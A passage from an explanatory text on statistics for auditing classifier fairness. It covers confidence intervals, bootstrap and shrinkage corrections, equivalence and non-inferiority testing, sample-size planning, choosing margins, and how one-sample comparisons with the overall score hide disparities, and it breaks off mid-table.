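To measure the uncertainty in a gap, the auditor should calculate an interval for the gap itself. In Wang's example, the standard error of the difference between the two selection rates is:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 40 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 200) ≈ 0.080

Going 1.96 standard errors either side of −0.10 gives her interval of −0.26 to 0.06.

Checking whether two separate intervals overlap, as the smartwatch study did, is a weaker test than testing the gap directly. Wang's two rates have standard errors of 7.2 and 3.5 points. For independent errors, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 8.0 points. Checking for overlap in effect uses their plain sum, 10.7 points. A direct test would therefore find a gap significant once it exceeded about 16 points, but the separate intervals would keep overlapping until it reached 21.

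The textbook standard error breaks down when a group is small or a rate is close to 0% or 100%. If a model gets all ten cases from a group right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though ten people had proved the model perfect. The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true rate that the observed count would not contradict, and works out the expected scatter separately for each one:

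[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For ten correct answers out of ten, the interval runs from 72% to 100%. The statistician Robert Newcombe devised a way to combine two Wilson intervals into one for the difference between groups. His method gives a range for Wang's example from 24 points lower to 7 points higher, so the simpler formula was good enough here.

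For measures such as AUROC, the confidence interval has no equally simple formula, so auditors often use the bootstrap. They draw a random sample with replacement from the test set, of the same size as the test set, and recalculate the gap. After repeating this thousands of times, they take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If some people contribute several cases, auditors should resample people rather than cases.

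Choi and colleagues recommend the bootstrap when collecting more data is impossible, but resampling cannot add information that the original sample lacks. If a model got all ten cases right, its accuracy will be perfect in every resample, and the bootstrap interval will have zero width. The bootstrap also does not correct for an unrepresentative test set.

Their own demonstration shows that a reported interval can also be too narrow. They trained a model on 70% of 3,630 students to predict who would graduate, and tested it on the rest. Among students who dropped out, the model wrongly predicted graduation for 67.9% of women and 61.6% of men, a gap of 6.3 points with a Newcombe interval from −2.8 to 15.3. The AUROC was 0.032 higher for women, with a bootstrap interval from −0.004 to 0.069. But for the AUROC interval they resampled all 3,630 students, including those used to train the model.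 Hanley and McNeil's formula, applied to the test students alone, gives an interval nearly twice as wide, from about −0.03 to 0.10.

### Why the largest gap is exaggerated

Even accurately reported estimates can mislead when an auditor tests several groups and reports the worst. Suppose the classifier's true accuracy is 85% for each of ten groups, and the auditor tests 40 people from each. On average, chance alone will put the lowest score about nine points below the true value and the highest about 17 points above the lowest. The ten-point gap in the worked example would be unremarkable if the auditor had chosen that subgroup because it scored lowest of ten.

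Lum and colleagues found the same upward bias in every summary of group disparities they examined, including the largest deviation from the average and the ratio of the best score to the worst. For the variance of scores across groups, they derived its exact size:

average measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

In one of their simulations, a model is 80% accurate for each of 100 groups of 50 people. The true variance in accuracy between groups is zero, but the variance measured by this formula would average 0.0032, equivalent to a standard deviation of 5.7 percentage points. An auditor can correct for this by subtracting the average squared standard error from the measured variance.

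Bootstrapping brings the problem back, because the resamples come from data that already contain chance variation and then add more. In 1,000 repetitions of the same simulation, 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance when the estimate was uncorrected or corrected only once. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract both layers of noise, and their "double-corrected" intervals contained the true value 99.7% of the time. When accuracy truly differed between the groups, the uncorrected intervals contained the true variance 15.4% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the double-corrected intervals.

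They also tried the method on a model that predicts from 1994 US census data whether a person earns over $50,000. Some groups were very small, with only about 15 people over 85 in the test set. The uncorrected intervals indicated that the model's success at identifying high earners varied by race and age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. An auditor using the standard summaries would have reported a disparity that the data could not establish. The corrected result does not show that the model is unbiased either, and Lum and colleagues say that small measured disparities do not guarantee a fair system.

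### Borrowing strength from other groups

Another remedy is to adjust each group's estimate using what the auditor knows about the others. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls extreme estimates towards the average, and does so most strongly for groups with little data. In a simple version, the adjusted gap is the observed gap multiplied by a weight:

weight = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the observed gap, and τ (tau) is the standard deviation of true gaps across comparable groups, assuming those gaps average zero. If τ is five points, the 40-person subgroup has a weight of 0.34, and its observed gap of ten points shrinks to 3.4. With 400 people and the same observed gap, the weight would be 0.84 and the adjusted gap 8.4 points. An empirical Bayes method estimates τ from the audit data, and a fully Bayesian method also accounts for uncertainty about τ.

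Shrinkage could help audits include groups they now leave out. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues note in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2024) that small samples can prevent any fairness assessment for some groups of test takers, and point to empirical Bayes methods as a better way to estimate these groups' SMDs. *An Empirical Bayesian Approach for Testing the Fairness of Automated Scoring* (2025) proposes such a method, designed to be robust to small samples.

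Shrinkage reduces error on average across all groups but can increase it for some. If the classifier's true accuracy for the 40-person subgroup were 15 points lower than overall, the adjusted estimate of that gap would average only about five points. The risk is greatest for small groups with low accuracy, which are often the ones auditors most need to find.

Shrinkage also assumes that the auditor has no particular reason to expect one group to differ from the rest. That would have been doubtful for the toe-sensor test for narrowed leg arteries, because melanin absorbs some of the sensor's light. Pulling the estimate for Black patients towards the average would have discounted a known physical reason for a gap. An auditor who uses shrinkage should also publish the raw estimates and group sizes, so readers can see how much of the result comes from the adjustment.

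### Deciding yes or no

The main objection to reporting estimates is that somebody, such as a regulator, still has to approve or reject the model, and a range from 24 points worse to 4 points better may seem unhelpful. People can also read the range selectively, with the developer pointing out that it includes zero and a critic that it includes 24 points worse. Even Choi and colleagues fall back on testing. They note that both of their intervals include zero and conclude that they cannot reject equal performance for men and women, which they could have concluded from a p-value.

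But a significance test involves the same difficulty, because it hides a judgment about how harmful each kind of error is. For the 40-person subgroup, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 72% chance of missing a ten-point gap. That balance makes sense only if false alarms do much more harm than misses, or if such a gap was already very unlikely. Few auditors who use the 5% level have considered whether either is true.

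An auditor can make the judgment openly. Suppose a regulator regards any shortfall of more than five points as harmful. Taking precautions is worthwhile when:

probability of a harmful gap > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a harmful gap is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should act once the probability of a harmful gap exceeds 10%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

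To get that probability from a confidence interval, the auditor also needs an assumption about which gaps were plausible beforehand. If every gap was equally plausible, the probability of a harmful one is about 76%. Under the shrinkage assumption that true gaps have a standard deviation of five points, it is about 35%. If missing a harmful gap is nine times as bad as taking unnecessary precautions, the regulator should take precautions under either assumption. If the two errors are equally bad, the assumptions lead to opposite decisions, so the regulator would do better to get more data, or to settle which assumption is more reasonable, than to rely on the p-value of 0.16.

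Developers also rarely have to choose only between releasing a model and withholding it. In spring 2024, Texas combined machine and human scoring on its state reading and writing tests, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. The machine scored about 9.7 million responses, and about 28% of these also went to human raters, whose scores were final. Those sent to raters included a random sample of about 10%, unusual responses, and responses on which the machine had low confidence. A developer unsure about a small subgroup could similarly release the model but send human reviewers a random sample of cases, plus extra cases from that subgroup. This would limit the harm and provide the data needed to narrow the interval.

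The approach works only if the regulator chooses the five-point limit and the cost ratio before seeing the results. If the developer can choose them afterwards, it can use almost any interval to justify a release. With a limit set, an auditor can also use a 90% confidence interval to test whether the true gap is within it.

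## The case for requiring evidence that gaps are small

A regulator can demand proof from anyone who calls a model fair. An equivalence test can show that a gap is smaller than a stated size, though not that it is exactly zero. The auditor sets an equivalence margin, δ (delta), which is the size below which a gap counts as negligible. The null hypothesis is then "the gap is at least δ", and the auditor may call the gap negligible only if the data reject it. This reverses the burden of proof that US courts place on a plaintiff who alleges discrimination.

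### Two one-sided tests

Write d for the observed gap (the subgroup score minus the overall score) and SE for its standard error. A gap of at least δ could run in either direction, so the auditor needs two tests:

T₁ = (d + δ) / SE

T₂ = (d − δ) / SE

A large positive T₁ is evidence against a shortfall of δ or more, and a large negative T₂ is evidence against an advantage of δ or more. The cut-off, t*, is the value that a t-distributed variable exceeds 5% of the time, about 1.685 for 39 degrees of freedom. The model passes only if T₁ is above t* and T₂ is below −t*. Statisticians call the procedure TOST, for "two one-sided tests".

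A false alarm now means passing a model whose gap is δ or more. The chance of this is still at most about 5%, even with two tests. The true gap cannot be both at least δ too low and at least δ too high, so at most one of the two null hypotheses is true. The test of that hypothesis wrongly rejects it at most about 5% of the time, and requiring the other test to reject as well cannot make a false alarm more likely.

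The procedure is equivalent to checking a confidence interval. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, give the short proof, which only rearranges the two conditions:

T₁ > t* means the same as d − t* × SE > −δ

T₂ < −t* means the same as d + t* × SE < δ

The values d − t* × SE and d + t* × SE are the ends of a 90% confidence interval, which leaves out 5% on each side. Both tests therefore reject exactly when the whole interval lies between −δ and δ.

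For the 40-person subgroup, suppose the auditor had set δ at five percentage points. Then T₁ = (−0.10 + 0.05) / 0.0694 = −0.72 and T₂ = (−0.10 − 0.05) / 0.0694 = −2.16. The second test is significant, which is good evidence that the classifier's accuracy for this subgroup is less than five points above its overall accuracy. The first test is not close to significant, so the data do not rule out a shortfall of five points or more. The 90% interval runs from about 22 points worse to 2 points better, extending far past the five-point margin on the worse side. The auditor has therefore shown neither equivalence nor, given the earlier p-value of 0.16, a difference.

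Often only a shortfall matters, and then the auditor can run the first test alone. Medical researchers call this a non-inferiority test and use it to show that a cheaper or safer drug works nearly as well as the standard one. The 40-person subgroup fails this test too. The test suits accuracy, because unusually good predictions don't harm anyone in the subgroup. It suits insurance premiums and selection rates less well, because an advantage for one group may disadvantage another.

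### Origins in drug testing

A company that wants to sell a generic drug has to show that the drug delivers about as much of the active ingredient to the bloodstream as the original does. A non-significant difference would be a poor standard, since a company could meet it by testing very few people. In the 1980s, analysts tried to prevent this with the Power Approach, which usually meant testing for a difference at the 5% level and also requiring an estimated power of 80%. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) evaluates this method against the two one-sided tests, which became the standard. Regulators now typically require the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two versions' average absorption to lie between 80% and 125%.

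The Power Approach is also the most careful version of the case for clearing a model, but it can fail a model because the auditor tested more people. Suppose two auditors measure the classifier's accuracy for another subgroup and both find 82%, three points below the overall score. The first tests 500 people, which gives about 80% power to detect a five-point gap, and the second tests 2,000. The first gets a p-value of 0.08 and passes the model, while the second gets a p-value of about 0.0005 and fails it. Yet the second auditor has much better evidence that the gap is under five points. The 90% interval for the gap runs from 1.6 to 4.4 points with 2,000 people but extends to 5.8 points with 500, so an equivalence test with a five-point margin passes the model only on the larger sample.

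### Combining the two kinds of test

An auditor can run a difference test and an equivalence test on the same data. The table shows the four possible combinations of results for the classifier, which has an overall score of 85%, using an equivalence margin of five points.

| Difference test | Equivalence test | Example | 90% interval for the gap, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not significant | Not passed | 30 of 40 right | −21.7 to +1.7 | The data are inconclusive |
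| Not significant | Passed | 374 of 440 right | −2.8 to +2.8 | Any gap is negligible |
| Significant | Passed | 33,800 of 40,000 right | −0.8 to −0.2 | A gap exists but is negligible |
| Significant | Not passed | 300 of 400 right | −13.6 to −6.4 | A gap exists and may be too large |

An auditor who reports only "no significant difference" puts the first two examples in the same category, although the first is compatible with a 20-point shortfall and the second makes even a five-point shortfall implausible. An auditor who treats every significant difference as bias makes the same mistake with the last two.

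The last combination covers two situations. With 300 of 400 right, the whole interval lies beyond the margin, so the gap is almost certainly too large. With 324 of 400 right, the difference is also significant, but the interval runs from 7.2 points worse to 0.8 worse, so the true gap could be on either side of the margin.

### How much data a pass requires

If the true gap is zero, the number of subgroup cases an equivalence test needs is approximately:

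n = σ² × (z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

Here σ² is the variance of a single result, which for a classifier that is right 85% of the time is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. For a 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.645. For 80% power, z₂ is 1.282, the value that leaves 10% in each tail, because a model with no gap can fail by chance on either side. With a five-point margin:

n = 0.1275 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.05² ≈ 437

The auditor therefore needs about 440 people from the subgroup, 11 times as many as in the example. A non-inferiority test needs about 315, since only a gap in one direction counts as a failure. The margin has a large effect on sample size because the formula squares it. A ten-point margin would lower the 440 to about 110, and a two-point margin would raise it to about 2,700.

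These figures assume no gap. If the classifier were two points less accurate for the subgroup, which is within the margin, it would pass only about half the time with 440 people, and reaching 80% power would take about 970 people. With fewer than about 140 people, the classifier would almost never pass, because the 90% interval would extend more than five points to either side even if the subgroup scored exactly 85%.

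Knopov had run into this problem in an earlier study, which compared two ways of training an image model and ran each only twice. The models were scored on telling familiar kinds of image from unfamiliar ones, and their average AUROCs were 0.702 and 0.708. The difference of about 0.006 was within the chosen margin of 0.01, yet the equivalence test gave a p-value of 0.33. The 90% interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043, almost four times the width of the band from −0.01 to 0.01 that it had to fit inside. A model's score changes when it is retrained from a different random starting point, and two runs are too few to estimate that variation well.

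Knopov and Shvai estimate from simulations that two runs per method would have shown equivalence only about 3% of the time, so the failed test reflects the small number of runs more than any difference between the methods. An 80% chance of showing equivalence would take about 12 runs per method if the methods were truly equal, and about 42 if the true difference matched the observed one.

When a developer retrains a model regularly, testing more people gives a fairness auditor a better estimate of how one version treats a subgroup, but it does not show how much the next version might differ. To support a claim about the training method, the auditor has to test several versions.

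The formula also needs the variance. For accuracy, the auditor can calculate it from the expected score, but for ratings or repeated training runs it has to come from earlier data. Knopov and Shvai estimated it from pilots of five runs per method, drawn from a public collection of 1,000 small networks. Experiments planned for 80% power succeeded only 60% to 66% of the time, mostly because the pilots tended to underestimate the variance. Using a deliberately high estimate raised the success rate to between 78% and 80%, but took about one and a half times as many runs.

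### An insurance audit with three verdicts

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, propose using equivalence testing to decide whether an insurer complies with fairness requirements. An insurer passes if the whole confidence interval for its price gap lies within the margin, and fails if the whole interval lies outside. If the interval crosses the edge of the margin, the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass and should lead to collecting more data. The 40-person subgroup would get this verdict.

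They tested the rule on quotes that the news organization ProPublica had collected from 34 car insurers across 923 Illinois zip codes. Every quote was for the same hypothetical driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents. The average quote was $482 in the 104 zip codes where at least half the residents were not white, and $356 elsewhere. Quotes were therefore 35.5% higher in those 104 zip codes, although the state's figure for insurance losses per vehicle was only 11.6% higher there.

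For each insurer, Huang and Hooker estimated how much more it charged in those zip codes after adjusting for the state's loss figure and for whether the zip code was in Chicago. They set two margins. The ratio of adjusted prices had to be between 0.80 and 1.25, and the dollar gap had to be less than 5% of the average premium ($18.51). All 34 insurers failed, with estimated gaps ranging from $34 to $158 a year.

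Equivalence testing did not change any conclusions in this case. An ordinary test also showed a significant difference for every insurer, because the gaps were large and there was plenty of data. The two approaches would give different results for an insurer with a small but detectable gap, but this dataset had none.

The choice of margin mattered more. At the insurer with the smallest gap, prices were higher in the mostly non-white zip codes, with a 90% interval of about 8% to 11%. That insurer would have passed comfortably on the ratio alone, but it failed because even the lower end of its interval corresponds to about $28, well above the $18.51 margin.

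An equivalence test also requires a confidence interval of the right width. A pricing algorithm always returns the same quote for the same details, but the usual formula for the standard error assumes that prices contain random noise. Huang and Hooker used a formula without this assumption, and their standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual ones. An auditor using the usual formula would have made the interval too narrow for some insurers and too wide for others.

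The results are meant as an illustration, not as a ruling on any company. The data describe neighborhoods, not individual customers, and cover only one type of driver. The insurance industry has objected that the state's loss figures do not match each insurer's own risks.

Huang and Hooker use a different rule for proxy discrimination, where a factor such as local risk partly stands in for race. They flag an insurer if adding race to the analysis changes the weight on that factor by a statistically significant amount and by more than 10%. They flagged 16 of the 34 insurers. The rule does not require evidence that the effect is small, so an unflagged insurer has not shown that its prices are free of proxy effects.

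### Certifying a violation

Setting a margin does not by itself put the burden of proof on the developer. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) also starts from a tolerance, the largest acceptable gap, but its null hypothesis is that the gap is within that tolerance. Rejecting this hypothesis certifies a violation, but failing to reject it does not certify compliance, for the same reason that an ordinary non-significant result does not show equality.

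To test for a violation in the 40-person subgroup with a five-point tolerance, the auditor uses the same T₁ of −0.72 but treats large negative values as evidence of a violation. The p-value is about 0.24, so the auditor can certify neither that the shortfall is more than five points nor that it is less.

Tang and colleagues applied their method to COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants whom it had scored as higher risk, Black defendants reoffended at a higher rate than white defendants, by at least 2.5 percentage points at the 90% confidence level. That is enough to certify a violation if the tolerance is one point, but not if it is three. The difference could still exceed three points, because 2.5 is only the lower bound.

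The paper distinguishes certifying a violation from screening for one. Certification should rarely produce false alarms, while screening can allow more of them to miss fewer real problems. With the paper's simulation settings, the most sensitive screening method has a false alarm rate of about 12.6% when the gap exactly equals the tolerance, compared with 5% for certification.

But the screening method seems unnecessarily complicated. Part of its statistic compares two random halves of the same subgroup, which gives no information about the subgroup's gap. Tang and colleagues' large-sample formulas imply that an ordinary one-sided test at the 12.6% level would have the same false alarm rate when the gap equals the tolerance, fewer false alarms when the gap is smaller, and a better chance of detecting gaps just above the tolerance. An auditor who wants a more sensitive screen can use a less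 strict significance level.

Their framework does not cover a developer who wants to prove compliance, which would require reversing the hypotheses. They leave a sensitive method for that to future research, so for now a developer would still need an equivalence or non-inferiority test.

### The incentive to test fewer people

Under ordinary testing, a developer with a biased model benefits from a small sample. A test on 40 people misses a ten-point gap about 72% of the time, while a test on 400 almost never misses it. The developer can take advantage of this without falsifying anything, just by keeping the sample small.

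Equivalence testing reverses the incentive to collect little data. With a five-point margin, a classifier with no gap has almost no chance of passing when tested on 100 people, an 80% chance with about 440, and a more than 99% chance with 1,000. A developer who believes the model is fair therefore has a reason to collect more data. A developer whose model has a ten-point gap gains little by testing fewer people, because the confidence interval becomes too wide to fit within the margin.

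Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe the choice as one between an optimist and a pessimist. Both ask whether the model reaches some minimum accuracy for every group, which is a question about whether each group gets enough rather than whether all get the same. The optimist assumes that the model does so until the data show otherwise, and the pessimist assumes that it does not. Each then reports the highest minimum that the model can claim:

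optimist's score = lowest value, over all groups, of (accuracy + 1.64 × SE)

pessimist's score = lowest value, over all groups, of (accuracy − 1.64 × SE)

For the 40-person subgroup alone, the optimist's score is about 86% and the pessimist's about 64%. The optimist would rate the classifier slightly above its overall accuracy, even though it got a quarter of the subgroup's cases wrong. If the auditor tested 400 people and accuracy stayed at 75%, the optimist's score would fall to 79% and the pessimist's would rise to 71%.

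Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect in 18 public datasets that fairness researchers often use. They trained models with between 10% and 100% of the data from the group that determined each score, and measured how the scores changed. The optimist's score generally rose, so they did not find the harmful incentive they had predicted.

This result is weaker evidence than it may seem. Adding data changed the models themselves, which tended to become more accurate for the group. Himmelreich and colleagues also measured accuracy partly on the models' training data. Their experiment suggests that developers can gain by collecting more training data, but it does not test the case that matters most in an audit, where the model is finished and the developer chooses only how many people to test it on. In that case, the incentive follows from how the test is calculated.

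They did find a harmful incentive in another fairness measure, which Kearns and colleagues proposed in 2018. It multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the data. The 40-person subgroup makes up 2% of the test set, so its ten-point gap counts as only 0.2 points. Adding 360 more people from the subgroup, with the same accuracy, would raise the figure to about 1.4 points even though the classifier had not changed. In the experiments, measured unfairness usually rose when the researchers added data only from small groups, and stayed about the same or fell when they added data from every group in proportion.

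### Who sets the margin, and when

Critics of equivalence testing can fairly object that the result depends on a margin somebody has to choose. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, compared human ratings of eight language models that had scored about equally badly. All 28 pairs were equivalent with a five-point margin, but only 24 were with a three-point margin. Knopov and Shvai report a 90% interval of 0.0067 to 0.0101 for the difference between two training settings, which narrowly failed the equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 and passed easily with 0.02.

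An auditor who uses an ordinary t-test also tolerates any gap too small for the sample to detect reliably, but never has to say how large that is. The equivalence margin is at least public, so people who disagree with it can argue for a different one.

A good margin depends on how much harm a gap would cause. Knopov and Shvai suggest using the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. In their example, they judged that an improvement of less than 0.01 would not justify using the more complicated of two training methods. For a classifier that handles 10,000 members of a subgroup each year, a five-percentage-point margin allows up to 500 additional errors. That might be acceptable for poor film recommendations but not for missed cancers.

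Medical researchers often set a non-inferiority margin so that a new drug keeps a fixed share of the existing drug's benefit, and an auditor could set a margin in a similar way. Suppose the classifier replaces staff who are right 79% of the time for every group. Its overall score of 85% is six points better, so a margin of three points would require the subgroup to get at least half of the improvement.

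Borrowed thresholds are more convenient but harder to justify. Huang and Hooker took their 5% margin from a draft Colorado insurance regulation and their 0.80 ratio from the standard used to detect adverse impact. They acknowledge that future margins should be based more firmly on what the additional premiums cost consumers.

The available sample is a poor basis for choosing a margin. With 40 people, the margin would have to be about 17 points for the classifier to have an 80% chance of passing. An auditor who chose 17 points for that reason would be allowing the model to treat the subgroup worse because there was too little data.

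The developer should not set the margin alone, because it benefits from a loose one while the subgroup is harmed by the model's errors. A regulator or professional body is a better choice if it consults the people affected. Huang and Hooker note that Colorado and New York State already require firms to show that their pricing systems do not discriminate, so regulators there could set margins as part of those rules. Where no regulator acts, an outside auditor or the organization buying the model could write the margin into a contract.

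Developers also have to set the margin before they see the results. The 90% interval for the 40-person subgroup extends to just under 22 points below the overall score. A developer who had already seen that interval could choose a margin of 22 points and declare the classifier equivalent. The 5% limit on false passes applies only if nobody adjusts the margin to fit the data.

Other choices can be adjusted in the same way. Huang and Hooker say the auditor should set the fairness measure, the definition of each group, the adjustments for legitimate risk factors, the standard error formula and the sample design before looking at any results. The auditor should then publish the interval alongside the verdict, so that a reader who thinks five points is too generous can check whether the model would have passed at three.

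### Small groups and useful systems

The most serious practical problem is that even a fair model would rarely pass when the subgroup is small. An exact non-inferiority test with a five-point margin would require the classifier to get at least 37 of the 40 cases right. If the classifier were perfectly fair, with a true accuracy of 85% for the subgroup, it would do so only about 13% of the time.

Collecting more data solves the problem for some groups but not all. Himmelreich and colleagues give an example with six characteristics, including gender, ethnicity and nationality, whose combinations produce 2,592 groups. Testing 440 people from each would take more than 1.1 million cases with known answers. Some of the groups may have fewer than 440 members in the whole population the model serves.

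Widening the margin for small groups would make passing easier but would protect those groups less. Himmelreich and colleagues argue that a fairness standard should never be lower for groups that have historically faced discrimination, and such groups are often small in the data. They criticize the measure that weights gaps by group size partly for this reason. If that measure allows a weighted gap of up to one percentage point, a model could misclassify every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the data and still count as fair.

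Failing to show equivalence does not show that a model is biased. Under Huang and Hooker's rule, a fair model with a small subgroup gets "insufficient information", which accurately describes what the auditor knows. The auditor can report that the model has passed for larger groups and that its performance for the small one remains uncertain.

The reply works only if regulators treat "insufficient information" differently from "fail". If both verdicts blocked a model, developers would have a new reason to manipulate the audit. They could merge several small groups into an "other" category, which might have enough people to pass while hiding a large gap in one of the groups. Fixing the list of groups in advance prevents developers from merging groups after they see the results, but someone other than the developer still has to approve the list.

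Demanding proof could also keep useful systems from the people they would help. A hospital might wait years to collect data on 440 patients with a rare condition from one ethnic group, while the model could be helping patients from every group. Huang and Hooker cite research suggesting that firms invest less in accuracy when they expect a rule requiring equal outcomes. They respond that this makes reliable audits more important, since a faulty test could cause those harms without protecting anyone.

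The strength of the objection depends on what happens after an inconclusive result. If the only options are full release and a ban, requiring evidence of equivalence for every small group would often do more harm than good. A regulator could instead allow release under human review and set a deadline for collecting more data and retesting with the same margin.

How much evidence to require should also depend on what the classifier would replace. If clinicians currently get 65% of the subgroup's cases right, a classifier that gets 75% right may be worth using even if it is less accurate for that subgroup than for everyone else. It would still correctly fail the equivalence test, but whether to use it is a separate decision. A developer should be able to argue that the classifier does more good than harm without claiming that the gap is negligible.

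## What a comparison with the overall score can miss

The tests so far have mostly measured a subgroup's gap from the overall score. That gap can be small, or exactly zero, even when a model works much worse for some groups than for others, and testing more people doesn't always reveal the problem. *KAISEN* (2026), which presents an audit method for clinical risk models, points out that a verdict of no material disparity looks the same whether the model has none or the auditor checked the wrong columns of data. An auditor who checks the right groups but makes the wrong comparison can also reach that verdict when a disparity exists.

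### Gaps that cancel out

Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate for three groups and 75% accurate for three others, and all six groups are the same size. Its overall accuracy is 85%. A one-sample t-test comparing the six group accuracies with 85% gives t = 0 and a p-value of 1, the least significant result possible, even though the classifier makes five times as many errors for the second three groups as for the first three.

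This happens whenever the groups are the same size and the measure is an average over cases. If group i has nᵢ cases and a score of sᵢ, the overall score is:

S = Σ nᵢsᵢ / Σ nᵢ

When every nᵢ is the same, it cancels out, and S is simply the mean of the subgroup scores. The numerator of t is that mean minus S, so it is zero whatever the scores are. The auditor could write down the p-value before running the model. (If all the scores are identical, the denominator is also zero and the test has no result.)

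When the groups differ in size, the numerator is:

mean of the list − S = −Cov(n, s) / n̄

Here n̄ is the average group size and Cov(n, s) is the covariance between size and score, which is positive if larger groups tend to score higher. The formula follows from the definition of covariance, because the average of nᵢsᵢ across groups equals n̄ times the mean score, plus the covariance, and dividing by n̄ gives S. The test can therefore detect only a relation between a group's size and its score. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) proves a matching result for models that sort cases into several classes. The average of the classes' AUROCs, weighted by each class's number of positive cases, equals the unweighted average only if those numbers have zero covariance with the AUROCs.

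Suppose the three groups with 95% accuracy have 500 people each and the others have 100 each. The overall score is then 91.7%, t is −1.49 and the p-value is 0.20. Testing more people in the same proportions would not change this, because the sample size is the number of groups, which is still six. Even if the three larger groups made up almost the whole test set, t would get no further from zero than −2.24 (p = 0.076), so the 20-point disparity would not be significant at the 0.05 level however many people were tested.

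The denominator is also a problem because it grows with the spread of the scores. If the scores in the last example were 86% and 84% instead of 95% and 75%, t would still be −1.49, since shrinking every gap tenfold shrinks the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. When the extra spread is unrelated to group size, only the denominator grows. The table shows two models tested on one group of 100,000 people and five groups of 1,000.

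| Large group's score | Small groups' scores | Overall score | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84.5% | 85.0%, 85.2%, 84.8%, 85.1%, 84.9% | 84.5% | 3.87 | 0.01 |
| 84.5% | 85%, 95%, 75%, 90%, 80% | 84.5% | 0.14 | 0.90 |

The test detects a significant difference for the first model, whose scores are all within 0.7 points of each other, but not for the second, whose scores span 20 points.

If every F1 score in the audit of the Kids Help Phone tool had been twice as far from the overall score of 0.64, the scores would have ranged from 0.54 to 0.74 instead of from 0.59 to 0.69, but the recalculated p-value of 0.27 would not have changed. That p-value is therefore not evidence that the disparities between groups were small.

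### A subgroup that is part of its own benchmark

An auditor who tests one subgroup's individual cases avoids this cancellation. But the overall score includes the subgroup, so the auditor is partly comparing the subgroup with itself. If the subgroup makes up a share w of the test set, s is its score and r is everyone else's, then:

S = w × s + (1 − w) × r

s − S = (1 − w) × (s − r)

A subgroup's gap from the overall score is always smaller than its gap from everyone else. For the 40-person subgroup the difference is trivial, because it makes up only 2% of the cases. The classifier got 1,670 of the other 1,960 cases right, or 85.2%, so the gap from everyone else is 10.2 points, compared with 10 from the overall score. If the subgroup had made up 1,000 of the 2,000 cases and each group's accuracy had stayed the same, the overall score would have been 80.1% and the subgroup's gap from it only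 5.1 points.

This also affects equivalence margins. If women and men each make up half the test set, a five-point margin around the overall score allows a gap of up to ten points between their scores.

A smaller gap would do no harm to a significance test if the standard error shrank in proportion, but it doesn't. Assume that individual results have the same standard deviation, σ, inside and outside the subgroup, and that the test set has N cases. The correct statistic compares the subgroup with everyone else:

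two-sample t = (s − r) / (σ√(1/(wN) + 1/((1 − w)N))) = (s − r) × √(w(1 − w)N) / σ

The one-sample test divides the gap from the overall score by the subgroup's standard error:

one-sample t = (s − S) / (σ/√(wN)) = (1 − w) × (s − r) × √(wN) / σ

Dividing the second by the first gives:

one-sample t = √(1 − w) × two-sample t

The one-sample statistic is too close to zero because the subgroup's score and the overall score move together. A chance run of errors in the subgroup also lowers the overall score, so the difference between them varies less than the one-sample formula assumes. When w is 0.5, the one-sample statistic reaches the usual cut-off of 1.96 only if the two-sample statistic reaches 1.96/√0.5 = 2.77. Without a real gap, this happens only about 0.6% of the time, rather than the nominal 5%. The one-sample test is therefore stricter and misses more real gaps than the two-sample test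 would.

| Subgroup's share of the test set | False alarm rate of the one-sample test | Its power when the correct test has 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.8% | 79% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 77% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 51% |
| 80% | 0.001% | 6% |

The error can change an audit's conclusion. Suppose a classifier is right in 830 of 1,000 cases for women and 870 of 1,000 for men, for an overall score of 85%. Testing the women against 85% gives a p-value of 0.09, and testing the men gives 0.06, so the auditor reports no significant difference for either sex. Comparing women with men directly gives a p-value of 0.012.

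The √(1 − w) result assumes that standard deviations are equal inside and outside the subgroup. If results vary much more outside it, the one-sample test can give false alarms more than 5% of the time rather than less. For a subgroup that makes up half the test set, this happens when the variance outside the subgroup is more than three times the variance inside it.

### Measures that are not averages over cases

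Both derivations rely on the overall score being an average over cases, as accuracy is. Sensitivity and precision weight the groups differently. Overall sensitivity, the share of people with a condition whom the model flags, weights each group by how many of its members have the condition. Overall precision weights each group by how many of its members the model flags. For these measures, the cancellation is exact when the groups have equal weights, which equal group sizes don't guarantee.

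Accuracy, precision and F1 can also differ between groups just because a condition is more common in one of them, as *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) shows with constructed data. For example, a model that correctly flags 90% of people with a condition and correctly clears 80% of those without it is 81% accurate in a group where 10% have the condition, but 85% accurate in a group where 50% have it.

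AUROC is different because it depends on pairs of one positive and one negative case. When the auditor pools several groups, many pairs contain people from two different groups, and no single group's AUROC includes those pairs. The overall AUROC therefore isn't an average of the groups' values under any weights. *Attributing AUC-ROC to Analyze Binary Classifier Performance* (2022) illustrates this with six cases in three groups of two.

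| Group | Model's score for the negative case | Model's score for the positive case | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
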